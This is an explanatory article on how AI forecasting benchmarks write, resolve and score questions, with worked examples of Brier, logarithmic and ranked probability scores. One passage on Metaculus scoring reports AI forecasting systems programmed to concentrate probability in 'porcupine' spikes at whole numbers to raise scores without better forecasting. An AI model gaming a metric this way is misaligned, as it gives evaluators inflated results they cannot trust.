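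Each database question asks for a probability at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Only the nearest dates have arrived so far. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions are mostly short-term and mostly from databases. It adds that some market questions, such as those on casualties in a continuing war or the price of a commodity on a given day, are much like the database ones. The company has a commercial interest in finding fault with the benchmark, but both points follow from how a round is put together.

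### Questions written after the event

A language model can turn any news story into a question, which removes the dependence on forecasting sites and databases. Dai and colleagues used this method to build Daily Oracle, a benchmark that grows every day. Their program picks six articles a day from outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three on prominent stories. A GPT model summarises each article, then writes two yes/no questions and two multiple-choice questions that the article answers. A cheaper model scores each question on seven requirements, for example that nobody could have known the answer before the article appeared. A question needs at least 13 of 14 points to be included.

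The program produced 31,510 questions from the news of 2020 to 2024, about 17 a day. No forecasting site covers events nearly as evenly over five years. To check the filter, Dai and colleagues had four people mark 60 of the questions. The filter's results matched their average judgment 85% of the time. But the four agreed with one another only modestly, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their judgments were a weak standard for testing the filter.

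One published example is a question about how many US states the total solar eclipse of 8 April 2024 will cross, "as reported by February 2024". Astronomers can compute an eclipse's path many years ahead, so the question tests factual knowledge rather than forecasting.

A larger difficulty is that whoever writes the question, person or model, already knows what happened. News articles mostly report events that took place, so questions written from them lean towards things that happened. Paleka and colleagues point out, for example, that "schools closing in Nevada this week" is a story, while schools staying open in Washington is not. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this bias and instruct their program to write one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" for each article, which balances the number of each.

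Balancing doesn't stop a question's details from giving away its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Daily Oracle question that asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. In October 2024, nobody had any reason to ask about a trash can on that block. The obvious explanation for the question is that somebody had found a body there, and the answer is yes. A careful forecaster who didn't know where the question came from would give it a probability far below 1% and get a Brier score close to 1, the worst possible. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they call that judgement subjective.

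They then measured how well a model could answer from such clues alone, with no information about the events. They trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier released in 2021, on the wording of earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes/no questions correctly, where the answers were balanced so that guessing would score 50%. It also reached up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%.

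The same kind of classifier scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold. Some of that small advantage may be legitimate, since a model can learn patterns from old questions, such as that new laws usually take longer than people expect. The much higher score on Daily Oracle is hard to explain except by clues in the wording. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the question-writing program with a newer language model and better instructions, the classifier's accuracy on four-option questions was 55%, so better writing removed some of the clues but left many.

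Questions written from news also miss outcomes that newspapers don't report. If a company shut down in early 2025, a forecaster in 2024 could sensibly have been asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But newspapers stop writing about a company once it has gone, so a program working from the news of late 2025 will probably never generate that question. Investors call this survivorship bias, because a study of today's companies misses the ones that failed.

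A partial remedy is to alter each question slightly so that the new version has the opposite answer. The answer to a detailed question is then not always "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that nobody would have asked the altered questions beforehand either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also write questions from published news, but they ask for free-text answers.

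### Questions written before the event

The clues disappear if the model writes its questions before anybody knows the answers. A system built by Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote questions this way between 27 September and 2 October 2025, about events due by the end of that year. The system uses agents, which are language models that search the web and decide what to look up next.

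1. The system starts from 2,500 pieces of text, of which 2,000 are recent news articles and 500 are forecasts of large American companies' revenue.
2. An agent reads each text, researches the subject and proposes between one and seven rough questions. This gave 14,073.
3. Another agent adds exact resolution criteria to each question.
4. Separate agents judge whether the question rewards research and good judgement, whether its wording is unambiguous, and whether an agent will be able to find the answer later. A question stays in only with the top mark on all three.
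5. A final check removes duplicates.

Only 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine. Without the web searches in the second step, the models wrote questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its organisers had already moved it to 2026. The method saves human labour but uses a lot of computing. Each draft needed one agent to refine it and four to check it, including one that made a trial forecast, for a total of roughly 70,000 agent runs.

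Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted about 75%, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Scores on the questions seem to reflect forecasting ability. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better, GPT-5 had 0.149, and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Predicting 29% every time, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.207.

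This method has its own bias towards questions about plans that fall behind schedule. Large institutions often announce plans, and a model generating questions from the news tends to produce ones about whether an announced step will happen within three months. Bosse and colleagues noticed that the answer to such questions is almost always no. The five models they compared gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, well above the 29% of questions that resolved yes. The subjects also reflect the news from the week the system ran. Gaza diplomacy accounts for 8% of the questions and Iran's nuclear programme for 4%, while very few are about science.

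### Establishing the answers

Good resolution criteria leave little to decide. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *From 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2023, will ACLED record 10,000* (2023) asks whether battles in Yemen will kill at least 10,000 people in the year. The criteria send the resolver to ACLED's online dashboard and list the filters to set, including the dates, "Battles" and "Yemen". Anybody who follows the steps on the same day will get the same number. (The RAND site has since shut down and kept only a read-only archive, so ForecastBench can expect no new questions from it.)

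Few questions can be resolved that mechanically, and checking the others is slow. Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of their questions by hand. Each took 13 minutes on average, even with AI tools. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 would take about 325 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work.

They therefore resolved the full set automatically. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer independently. When the agents disagreed, which happened on 131 questions, a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer. The system made four mistakes when checked against the expert's 100 answers. It recorded one "yes" that should have been "no" and one "no" that should have been "yes", and it answered two questions that it should have annulled.

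Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9% from four mistakes in a hundred, but the estimate is not very precise, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Paleka and colleagues cite a similar rate, 1% to 5%, for earlier work that resolved questions with the search tool Perplexity.

The hardest questions for agents to resolve are those where the right answer is "no" because nothing happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everybody would know, so finding no reports of an attack is good evidence that there wasn't one. But newspapers might not report that the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, so the resolver has to search the list itself. The Gemini agents found no reports and wrongly concluded that it hadn't happened. Most current agents also struggle to use web pages that require filling in a form and to find a particular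 figure in a long document.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among the agents is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among different models would be. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions gave different answers on 70 questions, and each differed from the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate forecaster on these questions. A model that gives an event a high probability may also be more likely to resolve the question as "yes" on weak evidence, which would make its forecasts look more accurate than they are, but so few errors were found that this effect is probably small.

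### Annulled, disputed and revised answers

Some questions cannot be resolved. The expert annulled three of the 100, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data and two because the source named in the criteria didn't publish the figure. The automatic system identified only one of the three. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

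From these three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need to be annulled, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. They take this as a sign that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. This is weak evidence because their 95% interval, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also ran for three months at most, while some Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves much more time for problems that require annulment.

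People with money at stake in prediction markets argue about how questions should be resolved. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially, and Alexander complains of people "gaming resolution criteria". A benchmark that takes its answers from a market also takes on its mistakes. Its forecasters also have to predict how the question will be resolved. If a question is likely to be resolved "no" on a technicality, the best forecast is low even when the event in its title is almost certain.

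Answers drawn from databases can change later. ACLED's *Data update* is a running log of additions and corrections to its conflict data. One correction lowered the number of armed clashes recorded in Brazil, and new data from Myanmar Peace Monitor, a partner organisation, filled gaps in that source's coverage of past years. To allow for such changes, the RAND site waited until 15 days after the year ended to resolve its Yemen question. ForecastBench rechecks every database question against the latest figures, so a forecast can go from right to wrong long after the event.

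Late reports probably also bias the answers to ForecastBench's conflict questions towards "no". These questions compare a count for the most recent 30 days with an average over an earlier period, and the recent count is too low while ACLED is still adding reports from the last few weeks.

### Scoring questions that are still open

Many market questions stay open for months or years. To avoid ignoring them in the meantime, Karger and colleagues provisionally score each forecast by its squared difference from the previous day's crowd forecast, then replace that score once the site resolves the question. They argue that crowd forecasts generally move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

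Provisional scores are much lower than final ones. Suppose a model forecasts 30% and the crowd forecasts 20%. The provisional score is (0.3 − 0.2)², or 0.01. If the crowd is exactly right, the event has a 20% chance of happening, and the model's expected final score is 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.09, or 0.17. The difference of 0.16 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can avoid. A model that forecasts 20% has a provisional score of 0 and an expected final score of 0.16, so the two models differ by 0.01 on both measures.

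This holds only if the crowd is right. If a model has good reason to forecast 80% when the crowd forecasts 20%, it gets a provisional score of 0.36, which is worse than if it had forecast 50%. If the event then happens, its final score is 0.04. Until questions resolve, this method cannot reward a forecaster for being better than the crowd.

### How wrong answers distort scores

Wrongly recorded answers hurt the scores of good forecasters most, which narrows the gap between them and everybody else. Suppose a benchmark records the wrong answer for a random 3% of its questions, which is within the range of error rates measured so far. A forecaster who always gives the true outcome a probability of 100% should have a Brier score of 0 but gets 0.03, while one who always says 50% still gets 0.25.

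| Probability, correctly stated | Expected Brier score, no errors | Expected Brier score, 3% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.215 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The logarithmic score, another common measure, reacts more strongly. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome, so 0 is perfect and more negative scores are worse. A 99% forecast of "yes" scores −0.01 if the recorded answer is "yes" and −4.61 if it is "no".

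If events happen 99% of the time and 3% of answers are flipped, the benchmark records "yes" with probability 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01, which is about 0.96. The logarithmic score is proper, so forecasters do best by stating the probability of the recorded answer, 96%, even though they believe the event is 99% likely. Saying 96% has an expected score of −0.166, compared with −0.191 for saying 99%. Without the errors, forecasters would do better by stating their true belief of 99%, which would score −0.056, compared with about −0.072 for 96%.

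Paleka and colleagues work out a general version of this for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If a share η of the answers is wrong, the forecaster scores better on average by never forecasting below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that amount. For 3% errors, the limits are about 5.7% and 94.3%. The upper limit is lower than 96% because the same cap applies to every forecast above it, including those only slightly over 94.3%. The gain in the average score is very small (less than 0.002) because few questions in this example have extreme probabilities.

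Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, a forecast of 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. If the benchmark wrongly records that the event happened, the forecast scores 0.9604, equal to the expected total for 49 such questions.

In practice, resolution errors are systematic, since an automatic resolver is more likely to miss an obscure event than a famous one. On a question about additions to a sanctions list, for example, a forecaster who correctly predicts additions may score worse than one who answers "no" because they expect the additions to go unreported.

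## Yes/no, multiple-choice and numerical questions

In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, 56% of the questions were yes/no, 31% were numerical and 13% were multiple choice. All three formats are closed, meaning the question sets out the possible answers in advance, as two options, a longer list or a scale. A program can mark the answers exactly and at almost no cost, but setting out the possible answers gives the forecaster some help.

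### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question asks for a single probability. Someone who guesses at random will be right half the time, so a good result on a few questions is weak evidence of skill. On ten such questions, a random guesser has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, compared with about 0.4% on ten four-option questions.

Luck also affects the results of good forecasters. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) introduced BTF-2, a backtest of 1,417 yes/no questions selected from the set by Bosse and colleagues. They ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that another model had found difficult. On 75 of these questions, the eight forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. If the benchmark counted only right and wrong answers, the agent's result on those 75 would depend on which run it submitted.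 The Brier score is less sensitive to this, because forecasts of 48% and 52% receive nearly the same score.

About 27% of the BTF-2 questions resolved yes, compared with 33% of yes/no questions in the Metaculus tournament and about 30% on the main Metaculus site. "No" is usually more common because people tend to ask about possible changes, and most changes don't happen by the deadline. Forecasting 27% on every BTF-2 question would give a Brier score of about 0.20. The Opus 4.6 agent scored 0.131, and comparing that with 0.20 is a fairer measure of its skill than comparing it with the usual no-skill baseline of 0.25.

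A yes/no answer leaves out most of what happened. One BTF-2 question asked whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had just begun a two-week warning strike and was threatening an indefinite one. The Opus 4.6 agent gave a probability of 72%. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December that included a 40% pay rise, so the question resolved no. Liptay and colleagues' more accurate system forecast 30%, partly because the talks were making progress. A 30% forecast based on the government banning the strike would have received the same score.

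Yes/no questions are also poorly suited to rare disasters. Zou and colleagues cite a warning by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that a yes/no question about such a risk does not capture how bad the outcome could be. For example, a question on whether an epidemic will kill more than 10,000 people resolves the same way at 11,000 deaths and at 11 million. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) points out that the Brier score is also insensitive to small probabilities. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 3% and 0.3% score 0.0009 and 0.000009, a negligible difference even though the first forecast implies ten times the risk.

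More fundamentally, whoever wrote the question has already thought of the event, so the forecaster only has to choose the probability. Zou and colleagues say forecasting competitions refine estimates of "known unknowns", and argue that noticing a possibility everybody has overlooked is far more valuable. A forecaster who suggested in 2019 that governments might close schools around the world the next spring would have given a useful warning.

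### Multiple choice

In a multiple-choice question, the forecaster usually divides 100% probability among the options. For example, Metaculus asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches in the global temperature record of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The options were the warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, and outside the top ten. The question resolved as second or third.

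The options narrow the problem and can hint at the answer. NOAA's record goes back to 1850, yet three of the four options cover only the ten warmest Marches, so a forecaster who knew nothing about the climate could infer that the writer expected a very warm month. Hints can be much stronger when the writer already knows the outcome and has to invent wrong options, as in Daily Oracle, where a small classifier did well from the wording alone.

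A forecaster can also answer a multiple-choice question by elimination, rejecting the weaker options without a clear idea of what will happen. *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 questions about the results of scientific experiments, therefore uses both multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can tell plausible outcomes apart, and free-text questions, which test whether it can produce its own prediction.

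When the options have a natural order, the usual scores do not account for it. Suppose a question asks where a year will rank among the warmest on record, and the correct option is "second or third". Two forecasters both gave that option 30%, but one put the remaining 70% on "warmest" and the other put it on "outside the top ten". The first was closer to the truth. A logarithmic score would rate them equally because it depends only on the probability of the correct option.

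### Numbers and dates

The simplest numerical questions ask for a single estimate. For example, a question in *Futurex Online*, a set of forecasting questions from August 2026, asks for the exact revenue that the electronics company Keysight will report for a quarter. The required answer is one number, with no indication of uncertainty.

Autocast also asks for a single estimate, so a forecaster who is nearly certain scores the same as one who is guessing if both give the same number. It measures error as a share of the range that the question's writer allowed, so the same miss counts ten times as much on a scale from 0 to 200 as on one from 0 to 2,000.

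Some beliefs can't be expressed as a single number. Zou and colleagues include a question on when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen, which it did on 8 November 2021. Suppose a forecaster had thought it equally likely to reopen in August or, if COVID-19 cases rose again, the following March. Every date from August to March would have the same expected error, including those in December, when the forecaster was sure it wouldn't reopen.

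A better approach is to ask for a distribution, which shows how likely the forecaster thinks each part of the range is. The ranked probability score is a common way to mark one. It divides the range into *K* bins in order and compares running totals:

RPS = (*F*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*F*₂ − *O*₂)² + … + (*F*ₖ₋₁ − *O*ₖ₋₁)², with *k* = *K*

Here *F*ⱼ is the total probability the forecaster gave to the first *j* bins, and *O*ⱼ is 1 if the outcome fell in one of those bins and 0 otherwise. The last bin needs no term because both values are always 1 there.

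Metaculus asked for the average US price of a gallon of regular petrol in April 2026, and the answer was $4.103. Suppose a forecaster had used three bins:

| | Below $3.50 | $3.50 to $4.50 | Above $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Running total of forecast | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Running total of outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gap | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |

The score is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and lower is better. Dividing by the number of boundaries between bins (two here) normalises it to a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.065.

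Each running total is a forecast on a yes/no question. This forecaster gave a 20% probability to a price below $3.50 and 70% to a price below $4.50, and the Brier scores for those forecasts are 0.04 and 0.09. The normalised score is the average of these scores, and with two bins it equals the Brier score. It is also proper, because forecasters who want the best average must state their true belief at every boundary.

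Unlike the logarithmic score, it rewards forecasters for putting probability near the correct bin. If the price had been below $3.50, this forecaster would have scored 0.64 + 0.09, or 0.73. A forecaster who had put 0.3 on the middle bin and 0.5 on the top one would have scored a worse 0.64 + 0.25, or 0.89. Both would have given the correct bin 0.2, but the first put more of the remaining probability in the bin next to it.

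### How Metaculus and BTF-3 score numbers

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score for numbers and dates. Forecasters submit a probability curve over the question's range, and the score is the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the true answer. If the whole range is 1 unit wide, a flat curve has a height of 1 and scores 0. A forecaster who spreads all the probability evenly over one tenth of the range has a height of about 10 there, and scores about 2.3 if the answer falls inside it. If the answer falls elsewhere in the range, the score is −4.6, because Metaculus adds 0.01 to every curve to avoid a height of zero, which would score minus infinity. If the answer falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome, as it would for a yes/no question.

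Because the score depends only on the curve's height at the true answer, developers found a way to raise their scores without forecasting any better. One question asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a particular month. The answer had to be a whole number, but the curve also covered the fractions in between. Some developers had programmed their systems to put all the probability into narrow spikes at whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". People have to draw their curves on a screen, so they couldn't easily do the same. When Metaculus notices such a question, it now converts it so that each whole number is a separate outcome.

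There are still too few results by format to show which kind of question AI systems forecast best. In spring 2026, a team of ten AI systems beat Metaculus' team of ten professional forecasters by 3.5 points per question on 21 numerical questions, but lost by 2.5 points on 63 yes/no questions and by 5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions. A year earlier, the AI team lost on all three formats, including by 23.2 points on numerical questions and 32.9 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus advises readers not to put much weight on these comparisons.

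BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2, has a larger sample, with 371 numerical questions and 2,015 yes/no questions. FutureSearch scores the numerical questions with a normalised ranked probability score and the yes/no questions with the Brier score, then combines the two. It counts each numerical question three times because it considers those forecasts more informative. Numerical questions therefore make up 16% of the set but 36% of the combined score. Claude Opus 5, the best single model, scored 0.116 on yes/no questions and 0.128 on numerical ones. GPT-6 Astra, run at low effort, did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 on numerical questions (0.130 against 0.135) and slightly worse on yes/no questions (0.137 against 0.130), though both gaps are within the margin of error.

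A score of 0.13 isn't equally good on both formats, even though they share a scale. A normalised ranked probability score is an average over boundaries, and boundaries far from any plausible answer are very easy to forecast. Adding one at $20 to the petrol question would lower the example forecaster's score from 0.065 to 0.043 without any meaningful change in the forecast. The width of the range can therefore still affect the score, as it does for single estimates.

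### IntervalQA and prediction intervals

An interval is a simpler way to express uncertainty about a number. A forecaster's well-calibrated 90% intervals contain the true answer nine times out of ten. Zou and colleagues published a separate dataset, IntervalQA, to train and test calibration, because Autocast had few numerical questions and their answers ranged over many orders of magnitude.

IntervalQA has about 30,000 questions with numerical answers, though the counts in the supplement add up to 41,813, a difference Zou and colleagues do not explain. None is a forecasting question. They come from existing sets, including the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, the quiz collections TriviaQA and Jeopardy, school arithmetic, the mathematics set MATH, the exam set MMLU and a calibration exercise from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. For each question, a model gives a best estimate and ten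 intervals, at confidence levels from 50% to 95% in steps of five percentage points.

Zou and colleagues measure calibration in four steps:

1. They sort the questions by the size of the true answer and divide them into bins with equal numbers of questions.
2. For one confidence level, say 80%, they find the share of answers in each bin that fell inside the model's intervals, and subtract 80%.
3. They square these gaps, average them over the bins and take the square root.
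4. They repeat this for the other nine levels and average the results.

Binning exposes errors that would otherwise cancel out. If a model's 80% intervals contained every small answer but only 60% of the large ones, the model could look perfectly calibrated overall, but the binned measure would give it an error of 20 percentage points.

Sorting by the true answer also penalises forecasters who are well calibrated but know little. Suppose a forecaster knows only that answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and gives 10 to 90 as the 80% interval every time. These intervals are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers fall inside them. With ten bins, though, the interval misses every answer in the lowest and highest bins and contains every answer in the other eight, so the measured error is 40 points. A low error therefore requires some knowledge of the answers as well as calibration.

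Zou and colleagues trained four sizes of DeBERTa on the set, using a method that widened the intervals when they contained too few of the correct answers and narrowed them when they contained too many.

| Parameters | Median error of best estimate | Median interval width | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 20.8 | 2,072.4 | 19.1 |
| 44 million | 20.3 | 1,115.7 | 16.6 |
| 86 million | 19.6 | 763.1 | 16.9 |
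| 304 million | 18.1 | 305.4 | 13.5 |

The larger models did better on the whole, though calibration barely changed between 44 and 86 million parameters. The biggest improvement was in the width of the intervals, which fell by 85%. But the largest model's typical interval was still about 17 times as wide as its typical error, so it would have been little use for making decisions.

Much larger models now tend to make their intervals too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions written from news articles, and let them search older articles first. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but its intervals contained only 79.1% of the answers, and DeepSeek v3.2's contained 61.5%. The benchmark also scores each interval by adding its width to 20 times its distance from the answer if it missed, both on a logarithmic scale, so that a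 model can't succeed by giving enormous intervals.

Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. Some of that fall may come from sorting the questions by their true answers, as in IntervalQA. Some questions also aren't really forecasts. One of the paper's three examples asks how much annual climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide by 2035, but governments had already settled on $300 billion in November 2024.

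Models are also overconfident outside forecasting. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% intervals on rough estimation problems contained the answer only 65% of the time. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, some of the models' 95% intervals missed the answer, and 72% of those were centred in roughly the right place but too narrow.

### Turning an open question into yes/no questions

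A numerical question is easy to split into yes/no questions because the boundaries can cover the whole scale. A question whose answer is a name is harder to split. A benchmark builder could replace "Who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine?" with a yes/no question about each of ten politicians, but the person who gets the job might not be among them.

When a question about who will be appointed is split into ten yes/no questions, one per candidate, the forecaster no longer has to think of the candidates. Including a little-known minister is also a strong hint, especially if the builder wrote the questions after the appointment. The scores can also overstate the forecaster's skill. Someone who knows nothing and gives each candidate a 10% chance gets nine forecasts nearly right and one badly wrong, for an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). If the builder failed to think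 of the person who gets the job, all ten questions resolve no and the same forecaster's score improves to 0.01, even if the forecaster didn't think of that person either.

The probabilities from ten separate yes/no forecasts can also add up to more than 100%, even though only one person can be next. Multiple choice avoids this, and a "someone else" option covers candidates who aren't listed, but it still doesn't test whether the forecaster could name them.

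The yes/no version is easier to mark, because a program can do it from the official announcement, while a free-text answer needs a person or another model to judge whether it names the right person. It also gives credit for a reasonable forecast that turns out wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives one candidate a 40% chance and another 35%, and the second gets the job. If asked for a single name, the forecaster would give the first and be marked wrong, but separate yes/no questions about each candidate would give some credit for the 35% assigned to the winner.

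Closed questions are the practical choice for a benchmark that needs to score thousands of forecasts exactly and with little effort. They are less suitable for testing whether a system can work out for itself what might happen, and newer benchmarks such as *FutureSim* (2026) use short-answer questions without answer options. Even these questions give some help, because a forecaster asked who will be the next prime minister can infer that the post may soon change hands, which can be harder to foresee than who will fill it.

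## Free-text questions: writing, marking and results

One question from Chandak and colleagues asks who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The forecaster has to give a name and say how likely it is to be right. The correct answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A program wrote the question from a news article. In December 2025 the team published OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 questions written in the same way, mainly for training forecasting models. They wanted free-text answers because a model trained on yes/no questions is rewarded about half the time even when its reasoning is bad, but it would rarely guess a name like Svyrydenko's by luck.

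### From news article to finished question

Chandak and colleagues began with 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. About three quarters came from Forbes and the Hindustan Times, and the rest from the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN. Two language models did most of the remaining work:

1. DeepSeek v3 read each article and drafted three questions, for a total of 744,963. Each draft had some background, resolution criteria and an answer of one to three words, copied exactly from the article.
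2. Llama 4 Maverick compared every draft with its article. It kept a question only if the wording looked forward in time and the article settled the answer beyond dispute, with no other answer possible. That left 295,274.
3. Where several questions from one article survived, Llama chose the one with the clearest answer and the widest interest, which left 157,260.
4. Llama looked for the answer in the background and resolution criteria and rewrote any passage that gave it away. A program then discarded the questions that still contained the answer, leaving 150,500.
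5. A filter removed questions with numerical answers, leaving 62,279.
6. Dropping everything that resolved before 2024 left 52,183, or 7% of the drafts.

Over 40% of the questions that reached the fourth step contained the answer word for word, although the drafting instructions forbade it. This can happen when the resolution criteria use the real answer as an example of the required format. Llama's rewriting fixed about 90% of these cases. The remaining tenth would be about 4% of the selected questions, which matches the drop from 157,260 to 150,500 questions.

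A search for the answer's exact words can't find subtler hints. The paper prints five sample questions in shortened form, and two of them reveal the answer. One asks which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025 and notes that South Africa holds the presidency. The other asks which country will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana transfer scheme. The full versions may be better, but summit hosts and pipeline routes are usually public long in advance, so neither question needs much forecasting.

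The fifth step removed more than half of the remaining questions, even though the instructions had also ruled out numbers. Numbers are awkward to mark by meaning because, if the answer is 42, a forecast of 41 is wrong but much closer than 400. Of the questions left, nearly 45% have a person's name as the answer and 20% have a place.

Newspapers sometimes report an event days or weeks late. DeepSeek therefore generated a resolution date for each question, and the program used the earlier of that date and the article's publication date. The training questions had no further date checks because of the cost. The training set cost about $2,200 to make.

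To test the result, Chandak and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-32B, each question with its source article. The model gave the recorded answer 95% of the time, so the articles nearly always support the answers. This test doesn't show whether anyone could sensibly have asked the question beforehand, and the pipeline relies on Llama to judge that.

### The 302 test questions

The team built the test set more carefully, using a stronger model, o4-mini-high, to write 1,000 questions from articles published between May and August 2025. The articles came from five outlets that had supplied no training questions (Al Jazeera, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV), so a model would gain little from having learned which stories Forbes tends to cover.

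Grok 4.1 Fast, a model with web search, then tried each question five times. The team dropped the 15% of questions that Grok usually couldn't answer, reasoning that they were probably flawed. Grok also looked for the date each answer first became public, and the team dropped questions whose answers had come out before May.

People read the remaining questions and rejected any that had more than one right answer, were of purely local interest, or concerned plans that could still change or matters already settled. The instructions give the example of asking who stepped down as CEO of a company in August 2025. Most CEOs stay for years, so the question mainly tests whether the forecaster knows who the CEO was.

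Only 302 of the 1,000 questions passed every check, and even these contain some hindsight. One asks what name the new pope will take "upon his election on May 8, 2025". Nobody could have known that date until the cardinals had voted, though knowing it doesn't help predict the name.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Answer matching uses a language model to check whether the forecaster's answer means the same thing as the true answer, given the question. A program that compared text letter by letter would mark "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" wrong if the recorded answer was "Geoffrey Hinton". People would mark it correctly but are too slow and expensive for thousands of answers.

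Marking is much easier when the marker has the true answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program could establish the correct marks. Agreement between the models' marks and the correct ones was measured by Scott's π, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the true answers and 0.98 with them. Even a version of Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when given the true answers. On two sets of exam questions in other subjects, recent models agreed with human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with one another. According to the paper, models from two years earlier would have done far worse.

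To mark forecasts, Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B during training and Llama 4 Scout for the final results. A model that had learned to exploit a quirk of the first marker would gain nothing from it with the second. The team also checked answers to 207 questions by hand. The two markers agreed with each other on about 97% of the answers, and the team agreed with them on over 95%.

A marking error rate of up to 5% is low for most purposes, but it matters when few answers are right. If 5% of the marks were wrong, all in the same direction, a measured accuracy of 33% would mean a true accuracy of 28% or 38%. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same marker makes similar mistakes on all of them.

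Some answers are hard to mark even for a careful person. For example, a forecaster may name two of the three people who share a Nobel prize. A sample question of this kind in OpenForesight's drafting instructions requires the names of everyone who shares the prize. If answers can only be marked right or wrong, a forecaster who names two of the three is marked wrong, the same as one who names none.

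Answers also differ in how specific they are. The marker in *FutureSim* rejects an answer vaguer than the true one, such as "a goalkeeper" for the footballer David Raya. Without that rule, "a politician" would count as a correct forecast for most government appointments. The rule can be harsh, though, on a forecaster who predicts talks in Qatar when the recorded answer is Doha. The marker also accepts answers more specific than the true one. If a news report says only that an army fired a missile, a forecaster who predicted a ballistic missile gets full credit, even if the army fired a cruise missile.

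Questions with several true answers are the most serious difficulty, because the marker compares each forecast with only one of them. Suppose three companies invest in a start-up in July and the source article mentions one. A forecaster who names either of the others is right but gets no credit. People removed such questions from the 302, while the training set relies on Llama to detect them. The study of answer matching by Chandak and colleagues suggests a better remedy, storing all the correct answers with each question. For forecasting questions, this would take extra research, since a single news article rarely gives the full list.

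### Scoring one answer

Because accuracy ignores confidence, Chandak and colleagues ask for an answer and a probability *q* that it is right.

The ordinary Brier score doesn't work for free-text questions. If it treated "my answer is right" as a yes/no question, a forecaster could get a perfect score by always giving an answer they know is wrong and assigning it a probability of 0%. The score must also account for the correct answer that the forecaster failed to name.

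The solution is to treat every possible answer as an option in a very long multiple-choice question. The forecaster gives *q* to one option and nothing to any other. If the answer is right, the only gap is between *q* and 1, so the squared error is (1 − *q*)². If it is wrong, the named answer adds *q*² to the error, and the true answer, which received no probability, adds 1. Subtracting each total from 1 gives the score:

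- right: 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- wrong: −*q*²

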